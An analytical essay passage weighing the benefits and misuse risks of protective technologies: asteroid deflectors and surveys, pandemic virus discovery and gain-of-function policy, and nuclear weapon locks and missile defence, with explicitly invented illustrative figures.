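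Asteroids would also be slow weapons. Founders Pledge quotes a RAND study which found that an attacker might have to wait a month or two for a suitable asteroid, and then at best some months more for it to arrive. (Most of the asteroids in that study would do only as much damage as a single nuclear weapon.) A government that wanted to force concessions from an enemy would find such a weapon nearly useless, since the political situation could change completely in the meantime. The delay matters less to someone who only wants to kill. The delay also protects people only if they notice the attack. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and suggested that an attacker might hide them behind the asteroid.

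The reply's strongest point is that anyone bent on mass killing has cheaper options, such as contagious biological weapons. A group that can move a large asteroid could almost certainly make those too. If the group would have attacked anyway, the deflector adds little to total risk. Founders Pledge is less confident in its argument that armies don't want such indiscriminate weapons, because the Soviet Union put great effort into biological weapons of doubtful military use.

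All this makes a deliberate attack very unlikely for now, and little support remains for the claim that one is much more likely than a natural impact. An attack that threatened human survival would be even harder. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has about a thousand times the mass of a 1-kilometre one, so changing its speed by the same amount takes about a thousand times the push.

Accidents and sabotage are harder to dismiss. Founders Pledge imagines a doomsday cult hacking a mission to deflect an asteroid that really is heading for Earth. The cult would only have to disable the mission, not aim anything. A mission can also fail halfway. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) describes what some call the "Real Deflection Dilemma", in which any deflection endangers people who were safe before. If the push is too weak, an asteroid heading for one country may hit another.

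Missions unrelated to defence could also disturb an asteroid's orbit. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) discusses Apophis, an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029. Some asteroids' paths run near small regions of space called keyholes, and an asteroid that passes through one will return on a collision course years later. Apophis poses no threat at present, but governments and companies are planning more missions to asteroids, and the paper recommends taking care not to nudge one towards a keyhole. The risk of doing so also seems small, but it could happen by accident, without anyone wanting a catastrophe.

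### If people settle in space

Founders Pledge concedes that asteroid attacks could become more likely if people settle elsewhere in the solar system. Its reasoning largely follows the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlers on Mars could bombard Earth without harming their own world. Earth's stronger gravity would make it an easier target than Mars, and Mars is closer to the main asteroid belt. Settlers who mined asteroids would also have commercial reasons to learn how to move them.

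The organisation still doubts that enemies would choose asteroids as weapons. Earth would have deflectors and early-warning systems, and a civilisation with that much energy to spare could build faster and more precise weapons. Enemies might also want to capture Earth's resources rather than destroy them. These guesses are reasonable, but nobody can describe such a society in any detail.

Refusing to build deflectors for defence would not prevent this danger, because the mining industry would learn to move asteroids anyway. Rules about how asteroids may be moved would then matter more. Founders Pledge suggests countries could share the exact paths of their deflections and set a minimum distance from Earth for mining, though it doesn't think donors should spend money on this now.

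### How the survey changed the sum

Sagan and Ostro opposed building deflectors early but supported looking for asteroids. The proposed Spaceguard survey would have used six telescopes to find more than 95 percent of the potentially threatening objects at least a kilometre wide within 30 years, for $300 million. Astronomers have since found about 95 percent of them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the risk in an average century with the risk in the next one.

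| Diameter of asteroid | Share found | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 km | about 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 km | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | less than 1 in 150 million |

Astronomers know the paths of the asteroids they have found, and none of the large ones is due to hit Earth in that time. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the ones they have missed. They have missed about 5 percent of asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, so the remaining risk from asteroids of that size is about 5 percent of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000.

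The survey lowered the estimated risk by showing that the asteroids it found were already going to miss. If it had found one on a collision course, the estimated risk would have risen sharply, and so would the value of a deflector. Instead, a deflector now appears about 20 times less useful this century than it did before the survey, while the risk of misuse is no lower. Ord thinks people are extremely unlikely to cause an impact, but that this may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

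The survey also creates a danger, because someone could use its list of potentially threatening asteroids to choose one to divert into Earth. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these per century would pass close enough to divert. If astronomers found all of the roughly 2,000 thought to exist, an attacker might have to wait only about five years for a suitable one. Ord gives a lower total of about 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. With 95 percent of those on the list, the same ratio of one opportunity per century for every 100 known asteroids gives about nine per century.

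The survey was still worthwhile. An attacker can't use the list without a deflector, but it is useful to everyone else immediately. Astronomers can also use it to predict where each asteroid should be, which gives them a better chance of noticing if somebody moves one.

### The scare over 2024 YR4

In late 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that was due to pass close to Earth in December 2032. It was far too small to threaten civilisation, but it could have devastated a city. By 27 January 2025 the estimated chance of an impact had passed 1 percent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations. The procedure it used was more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate later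 rose above 3 percent (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026).

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth often rises before it falls to zero. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region that includes Earth. As they make more observations, the region shrinks, and Earth takes up a larger share of it for as long as Earth is still inside.

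Further observations soon ruled out an impact on Earth, but left a 4.3 percent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Most astronomers expected not to see it again until 2028. In February 2026 a team found it with the James Webb Space Telescope, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that this reduced the uncertainty about its position by a factor of more than 30. NASA (2026) now expects it to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface, and sees no significant risk to Earth for at least a century.

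A country with a deflector ready in early 2025 might have been tempted to use it on an asteroid that was going to miss anyway. It would also have had trouble choosing which way to push, because nobody yet knew which side of Earth the asteroid would pass on. Waiting for more observations was cheaper and safer.

### When it is safe to wait

But astronomers found 2024 YR4 only eight years before its possible impact, much less warning than the decades Sagan and Ostro expected. Small asteroids are hard to see until they are close. People could evacuate the area threatened by one this size, so a failure to deflect it need not be a disaster, let alone an existential one. Large asteroids are easier to find early, but astronomers have missed a few, and one of those could still appear with little warning.

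A deflector built in advance helps only if the warning is too short to build one but long enough to launch one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that this is true of one in five of the impacts that could still happen. Having a deflector ready would then remove a risk of about 1 in 600,000 per century from asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. It would be worth having only if the chance per century that its misuse or an accident caused a disaster of similar size were lower than that. There are good arguments against using asteroids as weapons, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the chance is that low over the next hundred years.

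While they wait, people can also look for the remaining asteroids, study what they are made of, test small deflections on asteroids that can't be pushed into Earth, and agree on who would decide to launch a mission. These preparations shorten the time needed to stop a threat once it is discovered, so a shorter warning is enough. Hera didn't get a close look at the results of the DART crash until four years later, which would be a long time to lose if an asteroid were already on its way.

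Waiting is a good policy for large asteroids because people can usually see them coming, and because an asteroid doesn't become more likely to hit Earth when nobody has a deflector. It would be a much worse policy against an attacker who gives no warning and chooses a target because it is undefended.

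## Searching for pandemic viruses: when protective knowledge can be misused

Astronomers can safely publish a list of dangerous asteroids because almost nobody could divert one. A list of the animal viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would be riskier to publish, because thousands of people have the skills to make a virus from its genome. For more than a decade the United States paid researchers to look for viruses that might belong on such a list.

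### PREDICT and DEEP VZN

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran the first large programme, PREDICT, from 2009 to 2020. Its teams sampled wild animals in more than 30 countries and found about 1,200 new viruses. The programme was meant to find viruses before they infected people, so that health officials could keep people away from the animals that carried them and drug companies could start work on vaccines.

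In October 2021 USAID announced a successor called DEEP VZN, with a budget of $125 million over five years. According to Donovan Smith's *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (2023), Washington State University and its partners planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, in Kenya, Senegal, Peru, Vietnam and Thailand. DT Next gives a target of about 48,000. The group wanted to identify viruses that might someday spread to people and to help laboratories in those countries do such work safely.

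BMJ Group reports that in December 2021, soon after the programme began, two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to shut it down. Senator Jim Risch, the top Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, says in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that he put a hold on all its funding. In July 2023 USAID told Senate staff that it was ending DEEP VZN, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The researchers had spent about $7.6 million on the programme. Matheny thought the agency had probably concluded that the risks exceeded the benefits, while Tom Kawula, one of the lead researchers, said the project had become caught up in politics.

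The critics had two dangers in mind. Risch worried mainly that viruses would escape because USAID couldn't supervise the work properly, a danger that better training and equipment would reduce. The other danger is that the research would succeed and someone could misuse the published results. Safer laboratories wouldn't reduce this danger, because the person misusing the results could be anywhere.

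### Esvelt's argument

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, explained the second danger to a congressional subcommittee in December 2021. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, argues that anyone who wants to start a pandemic has to know which virus would do it and then get hold of it. Getting hold of it used to be the main obstacle. Now that companies sell made-to-order DNA, many trained biologists could make a virus from its genome, but they don't know which one to make. Millions of viruses exist in nature, and Esvelt thinks only a few hundred could cause a pandemic, so an attacker who picked one at random would almost certainly fail. Research that identified the dangerous ones would remove this protection.

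Nobody knows how many people could use such a result. In his testimony, Esvelt estimated 5,000. He started with two million people who had earned relevant doctorates over 30 years, then assumed that one in 20 had some of the necessary training and that one in 20 of those was good enough. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) estimates 30,000. It starts with 2,500 American doctorates in virology, adds three times as many from related fields, and triples the total to cover the rest of the world. Both are rough guesses, and they differ by a factor of six. Hardly any of the people counted would want to hurt anyone.

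Esvelt also thinks virus prediction would give little protection. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in less than two days, so knowing about the virus in advance would have saved almost no design time. Testing takes much longer, and researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works against a disease nobody has unless they deliberately infect volunteers.

Esvelt disputes the common reply that somebody will find these viruses anyway, so responsible scientists should find them first. He argues that terrorists can't do research on this scale, and that powerful states have little use for a weapon that would also kill their own people, though he concedes that the Soviet biological weapons programme is a counterexample. The United States spends more than anyone else on the search, so if it and its allies stopped, he expects others would need at least some years to identify a credible pandemic virus.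 If he is right, the baseline is a long delay, during which people could build better defences. Much of his case depends on this prediction, which is hard to check.

### What virus discovery has achieved

Virus discovery seems to help after an outbreak has started. *Virus Field Research* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that such research was useful for responding to outbreaks and, to some extent, for predicting them. Experts also told the auditors about preventive measures that drew on this research, but it was difficult to establish whether those measures had prevented anything.

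Finding viruses before they cause outbreaks has had mixed results. Studies published in 2013 and 2015 showed that certain bat coronaviruses could infect human cells, a useful warning that did not prevent the Covid pandemic. The Covid vaccines drew on years of work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, which scientists had discovered because people were already ill. Early discovery also may not lead to a vaccine. Scientists found Zika in a monkey in 1947, and there was still no vaccine when the virus reached the Americas in 2015.

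The search for pandemic viruses may also have been less dangerous than Esvelt feared. He says leading scientists had spent well over $100 million on it without finding any truly credible threats. If DEEP VZN had found none either, it would have given attackers nothing to use, but it would also have given little protection.

But if the search did succeed, a short list would be more useful to an attacker than to a defender. As an invented example, suppose 300 viruses could cause a pandemic, each is equally likely to cause the next natural one, and researchers identify ten of them. There is only a one in 30 chance that the next natural pandemic comes from the list, but an attacker could use any of the ten. In reality, the viruses that people encounter most often are probably easier to find and more likely to spread naturally, so a real list would help defenders somewhat more than this example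 suggests.

Esvelt supported some of DEEP VZN's work, including monitoring people who are often in contact with wild animals and researching how to reduce that contact. He objected to the experiments that show which viruses could cause a pandemic, and estimated that these make up less than one percent of virology. Much of the protection can therefore continue without the most dangerous work, so it would be a mistake to judge the programme as a single technology.

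### How many people, and how often?

Whether a published list does more good than harm depends on how many people could misuse it and how often one of them would. Let N be the number of people who could use the list, and p the chance per year that any particular one of them causes a pandemic with it. Natural pandemics happen about once every 20 years, according to Esvelt. If virus discovery prevents a share f of them, and a deliberate pandemic does as much harm as a natural one, the list helps only if

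N × p < 0.05 × f

The table shows how small p has to be. The values of N are Esvelt's, but the values of f are invented for illustration.

| People who could use the list | If discovery prevents every natural pandemic | If it prevents one in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6 million |

In his testimony, Esvelt generously assumed that prevention would be perfect and that there would be no laboratory accidents. He argued that if it was unclear whether the list was worth having even then, it wasn't worth having in reality.

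There is almost no evidence about p. Esvelt's best example is Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme and reportedly tried to obtain the Ebola virus. Suppose there were 10,000 similarly skilled people over the past 30 years (another invented figure), and Endo was the only one who would have caused a pandemic if he could. Then p would be one in 300,000 per person per year. That is low enough for the list to help if only 5,000 people could use it and it prevented every natural pandemic, but too high in the other three cases. One case is too few to estimate a rate from. An attacker who released several viruses at once could also do far more harm than a single natural pandemic, and p would then have to be even smaller for the list to help.

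The list looks worse when judged by existential risk rather than deaths. Humanity has survived every natural pandemic so far, and the risk of extinction from all natural causes together is less than one in 870,000 per year, so preventing all future natural pandemics would lower the risk by less than that. If one deliberate pandemic in a thousand led to extinction (again an invented figure), and 5,000 people could use the list, the list would add to extinction risk on net if p was above about one in 4.4 million. Esvelt thinks societies could collapse if essential workers stopped supplying food, water and power, though he doesn't consider this especially likely. A virus-hunting programme might therefore save lives on average and still add existential risk.

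### Information that cannot be withdrawn

A government can't withdraw a genome that other people have copied the way it could dismantle an asteroid deflector. In 2005 scientists finished publishing the genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to Esvelt, this immediately gave more people access to the virus than were authorized to launch nuclear weapons. The virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because people have some immunity to related strains, but the next published genome might be more dangerous.

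The number of people who can use a published result also grows over time. Esvelt cites a finding that when a leading laboratory makes a typical advance in biotechnology, other laboratories can reproduce it within a year, undergraduates within five years, and high school students within 12 or 13. A result that only a hundred specialists can use today may be much more dangerous in ten years. Publishing a software flaw is less risky in this respect because the developer can usually patch it, which nobody can do for a weakness in the human immune system.

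Waiting allows publication later, when it may be safer. Esvelt estimates that secure screening of all DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If 300 people could use the list instead of 30,000, and the list prevented every natural pandemic, it would help as long as p was below one in 6,000. Screening is still far from universal. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the new American rules apply to federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend them to everyone else.

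Keeping results secret also has drawbacks. Other scientists can't check them, and a country might reasonably object if foreign researchers found a dangerous virus in its bats and refused to identify it.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Some researchers make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, a practice usually called gain-of-function research. In 2012 two teams published studies in which they had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought this would help people recognise dangerous mutations in nature, while critics worried about accidents and about others copying the work. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS.

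In *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published that year, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of accidents. Records from high-security American laboratories suggested about a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. They combined this with a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would spread widely. They estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic and would cause an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

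Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied in 2015 that general accident records were of little use for judging the risk at his own laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is more than three million times lower than the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

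I find Fouchier's figure hard to believe, though he was right that laboratories differ. For probabilities this small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his safety assumptions are wrong and the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct. The risk would then be about one in 10 million per year, which is thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure but still much lower than theirs.

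The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an independent assessment of gain-of-function research from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which published it in 2016. There was too little data on accidents to estimate absolute risks reliably, so the firm mainly compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones. This comparison helps identify the most dangerous experiments, but it can't establish whether the benefits of the whole field exceed its risks. Also in 2016, a federal advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

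Ten years later, experts still disagree about the benefits. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports interviews with eight of them. Seven said the more worrying kind of gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said it could be dangerous. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from this research. One expert thought it had caused the Covid pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pandemic's origin remains unproven.

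American policy has nevertheless become much stricter. President Trump ordered a crackdown in May 2025, and NIH suspended funding the following month. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and have any of seven kinds of outcome, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals, which partly answers one of Esvelt's 2021 complaints, that funders and researchers were reviewing the security risks of their own work. The suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due within 180 days.

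The rules may restrict too much harmless research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that a broad ban will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

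The policy also leaves gaps. It generally allows purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents. It would apparently also allow a project that only collected and ranked natural viruses, because all seven outcomes involve changing a pathogen or its host, or bringing back an extinct pathogen. NIH has closed the second gap in one of its own programmes. In October 2026 it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission.

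### Protection that tells an attacker little

Some defences, such as cleaner air, work even if nobody knows which virus is coming. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt says that overhead lamps producing a certain kind of ultraviolet light could remove more than 90 percent of the pathogens in the air and on surfaces within seconds, and appear to be harmless to people. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, also recommend ventilation and reliable protective equipment. Published research on air filters does not help an attacker obtain a virus.

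Removing 90 percent of the pathogens in a room doesn't necessarily prevent 90 percent of infections, because people also infect each other at home and in places without lamps. But air cleaning that works poorly would mostly waste money, while even an ineffective virus prediction programme might produce a dangerous genome.

Sequencing the genetic material in sewage can provide an early warning of a spreading virus. Laboratories look for any sequence that is becoming more common from week to week, as a spreading virus's would, so they don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. The method may reveal the genome of a new virus, but only once people are infected, when doctors need that information anyway. Sequencing is useful only if somebody acts on the warning.

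Some kinds of vaccine research are more useful to an attacker than others. Jonas Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz compared the main approaches in *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022). Some vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into the body. Developing them can produce knowledge that would help someone engineer a harmful virus, and may increase the number of people with the skills to do so. RNA vaccines deliver the instructions without a virus and have much less potential for misuse. Sandbrink and Koblentz therefore suggest prioritizing investment in promising RNA vaccines. If development of virus-based vaccines continues, they recommend using viruses that don't cause disease in humans.

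A vaccine method with less potential for misuse can be the better choice even if it protects somewhat less well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a virus-based method cuts risk by 1 percentage point but adds 0.4 points through misuse, while an RNA method cuts risk by 0.8 points and adds 0.1. The RNA method then reduces risk by 0.7 points overall, compared with 0.6 for the virus-based method. If RNA vaccines worked badly against a particular disease, the virus-based method could be the better choice, since avoiding it might leave people with no vaccine.

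## Nuclear locks and missile defence: how rivals and users respond

Governments with nuclear weapons react to their rivals' protective technologies, and soldiers react to the ones they have to use, whereas an asteroid does not react to a deflector. These reactions can cancel the protection a technology was supposed to give. The trouble with coded locks on nuclear weapons came mainly from the armed forces that had to use them, while rivals have caused most of it with missile defence.

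### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents detonation until someone enters the right code. The first ones were three-digit combination locks, and later versions take codes of 6 or 12 digits. A thief might have been able to wire around the early locks, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. The more advanced types also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to get around the lock, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory. In *Differential technology development*, Sandberg counts the locks as a safety technology because they modify the weapon itself.

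The locks guard only against unauthorised use. Other devices are meant to prevent a detonation in a fire or a plane crash, and no lock can stop a president who has the code from using it in response to a false alarm.

American officials wanted the locks because they worried more about their allies than about their own officers. In 1960 a congressional team visited NATO bases in Europe and found planes loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At a German airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead. After reading the team's report, President Kennedy stopped sending more of these weapons to the allies. In June 1962 he decided to buy locks for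 all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces, in the order *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

### The all-zero code

The military did not want the locks. Commanders need weapons that always work when a president orders their use and never work otherwise, and a lock that helps with the second aim can interfere with the first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. The developers originally called the device a "prescribed action link", but changed the name partly to make it sound less restrictive.

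The United States was slow to fit the locks. Some weapons had them by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, so Kennedy ordered the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without presidential permission. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the US defence secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no locks, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. Fitting the remaining locks took another two years.

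Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the US Air Force had set the code for unlocking its silo-based Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because it worried more about delays than about unauthorised launches. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman. Even if Blair was right, the zeros would at most have broken the spirit of Kennedy's order, because the order covered only NATO weapons and this lock was on the missile, not inside the warhead.

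Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. An official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 change that removed the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only as part of a launch order. The documents support Blair's claim that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, although the Air Force may have thought of the zeros as a blank setting rather than a code.

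Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed the locks were working until Blair told him otherwise in 2004. A safeguard that leaders wrongly believe is working can be worse than none if it makes them less careful.

The change in 1977 came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, who would then be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and real codes were meant to make up for it. The users therefore gave up some of the extra safety to reduce staffing costs. The codes probably still reduced risk overall, since Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

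Sandberg concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them late. Estimates of how much risk a safety technology averts should therefore reflect how people will actually use it, since it may avert much less than its designers intended.

### Should nuclear states share their locks?

If locks prevent unauthorised launches, there seems to be a good case for every nuclear state having them. American officials described theirs publicly in the 1960s, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. Sharing the hardware is harder, because a lock deep inside a warhead has to fit the warhead's design, and each side might learn secrets about the other's weapons. The recipient may also suspect a hidden switch that would disable its arsenal. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not hand over its own locks.

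Locks may also lead states to give up a cruder safeguard. Some states store their warheads away from the missiles, so nobody can launch one quickly, whether by mistake or without permission. A government with good locks may feel safe enough to put the warheads on the missiles and keep them ready to fire. The American experience gives this worry some support, because the armed forces eventually accepted locks on the grounds that they could then disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

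Suppose a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and that (to use invented figures) the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in 10,000, as is the chance that its leaders launch by mistake. Locks would cut the first chance to 1 in 100,000. But if the leaders then keep the missiles ready to fire within minutes, the chance of a mistaken launch might rise to 5 in 10,000, and the total risk would go up from 2 to 5.1 in 10,000. If the state already kept its missiles ready, the locks would cut the risk of an unauthorised launch and add almost no other risk.

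The move towards readiness has some benefit, because dispersed weapons are also harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which gives leaders less reason to fire in a hurry. Still, it makes sense to offer locks first to states that already keep their weapons on alert. For other states, it would be better to tie the offer to a promise to keep storing warheads separately.

### Why a shield can reward striking first

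Missile defence uses interceptors to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. It can work much better for a country that attacks first, although it seems even more clearly protective than a lock.

Suppose country A has 90 interceptors, each of which always destroys one warhead, and country B has 1,000 warheads. All figures in the table are invented.

| What happens | Warheads B launches | Stopped | Get through |
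| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B attacks with everything | 1,000 | 90 | 910 |
| A strikes first and destroys 600 | 400 | 90 | 310 |
| A strikes first and destroys 900 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B launches one by accident | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shield stops only a small fraction of a full attack, but most of a weak retaliation. Without it, A could expect 100 warheads to land on its territory even after a very successful first strike, which should be enough to deter anyone. With it, A could expect ten. That would still be a catastrophe, but in a crisis a leader who thought war was coming anyway might prefer ten to the 910 that would land in a full attack.

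B's leaders can make the same calculation. They may decide to launch at the first sign of an attack, before they lose their weapons, which would make them more likely to launch on a false alarm. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping many weapons on high alert "may create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Bush was talking about American missiles, but his warning also applies to a rival's.

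B could also build more warheads. To get 100 through after a first strike, it now needs 190 to survive. If only one in ten survives, it needs 1,900 in total, so 90 interceptors could lead B to build 900 more warheads. If B attacked with all of them, 1,810 would get through, compared with 1,000 before A had a shield. A less dangerous response would be to put weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, so that 19 percent survive instead of 10.

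Real interceptors often miss, and decoys can divert them. If half of A's interceptors fail, 55 of the 100 surviving warheads get through, and a first strike looks much less attractive. But B's planners can't count on those failures, so they may prepare for a shield that works. A poor shield could then give A little protection but still provoke as strong a response as a working one.

A lock does none of this, because if the United States locks its missiles, it can still retaliate against Russia, and Russia can still destroy as much as before. Russia is slightly safer, since a rogue American crew can no longer attack it. The main exception is when only a few people hold the codes, because a rival might hope to kill them in a surprise attack and leave the arsenal locked. Governments can reduce this risk by giving codes to several commanders in different places, but more people could then misuse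 them.

### How rivals have responded

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. The United States responded by developing missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and deployed the first in 1970. It was also reacting to a second Soviet system, known as the Tallinn line. American analysts argued for years about whether this system could stop missiles, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

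The Moscow system was one reason for the multiple warheads, and another was that they were a cheap way to hit more targets. The two countries agreed in 1972 to keep their defences small, but the United States kept deploying multiple warheads and the Soviet Union soon followed. These weapons created a new reason to strike first, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

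The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A later protocol cut this to one site each. Fear of an endless race between defences and missiles was a major reason for the treaty, though it helped that the defences were expensive and might not have worked. The Americans closed their only site in 1976, within months of finishing it. Each side could check the other's large radars and launchers with its own satellites.

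In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative never produced such a shield, but disagreement over it helped prevent a deal on deep nuclear cuts at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. The following year the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped making limits on the programme a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to large cuts in their long-range weapons. So a shield project doesn't always lead to bigger arsenals, at least while it remains mostly research and relations are improving.

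The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, mainly because it wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The link is unusually clear because Russia had made its approval of START II conditional on the ABM Treaty. But START II had never come into force, and Russia had other reasons to keep those missiles, which were a cheap way to maintain a large arsenal. Russia's deployed arsenal also kept shrinking for years.

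In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The heavy Sarmat missile is weak evidence for his claim because it replaces a Soviet missile that was wearing out anyway. The nuclear-powered cruise missile and the long-range nuclear torpedo are better evidence because their main advantage is that they avoid interceptors. They would be slow and awkward ways to attack a country without missile defence.

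China had more reason to worry than Russia. The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which made almost no difference to an arsenal as large as Russia's. But in 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, so it was close to the third row of the table. In 2021 satellite images revealed about 300 new Chinese missile silos, and China now has more than 600 warheads. Missile defence is probably part of the reason, but the build-up came almost 20 years after the withdrawal, and China also wants great-power status and more freedom to act over Taiwan. Some supporters of missile defence argue that opponents kept the American shield small for decades and China expanded anyway. They are right that limiting a shield doesn't guarantee that a rival will limit its arsenal, but this doesn't show that a larger shield would have had no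 effect.

### The case for missile defence

A shield could save a city from an accidental or unauthorised launch, as the last row of the table shows, and could do so even if the country that owns the missile has refused to install locks. It could also stop most of an attack by a state with a small arsenal. In a larger war, every warhead it stopped might save hundreds of thousands of lives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* that defences also give leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expects to stop a single missile doesn't have to retaliate before finding out who launched it and why.

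Defending missile silos or command centres can make a first strike less attractive, because the defender is more likely to be able to retaliate. Defending cities has the opposite effect, since it weakens the other side's retaliation. But a rival may not believe a defence will stay limited. In 2020 the United States tested the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor designed for regional defence, against an intercontinental missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that this could provoke a response even though the interceptor was not developed to stop such missiles, and that plans to connect regional and national defences threaten the deterrents of Russia and China.

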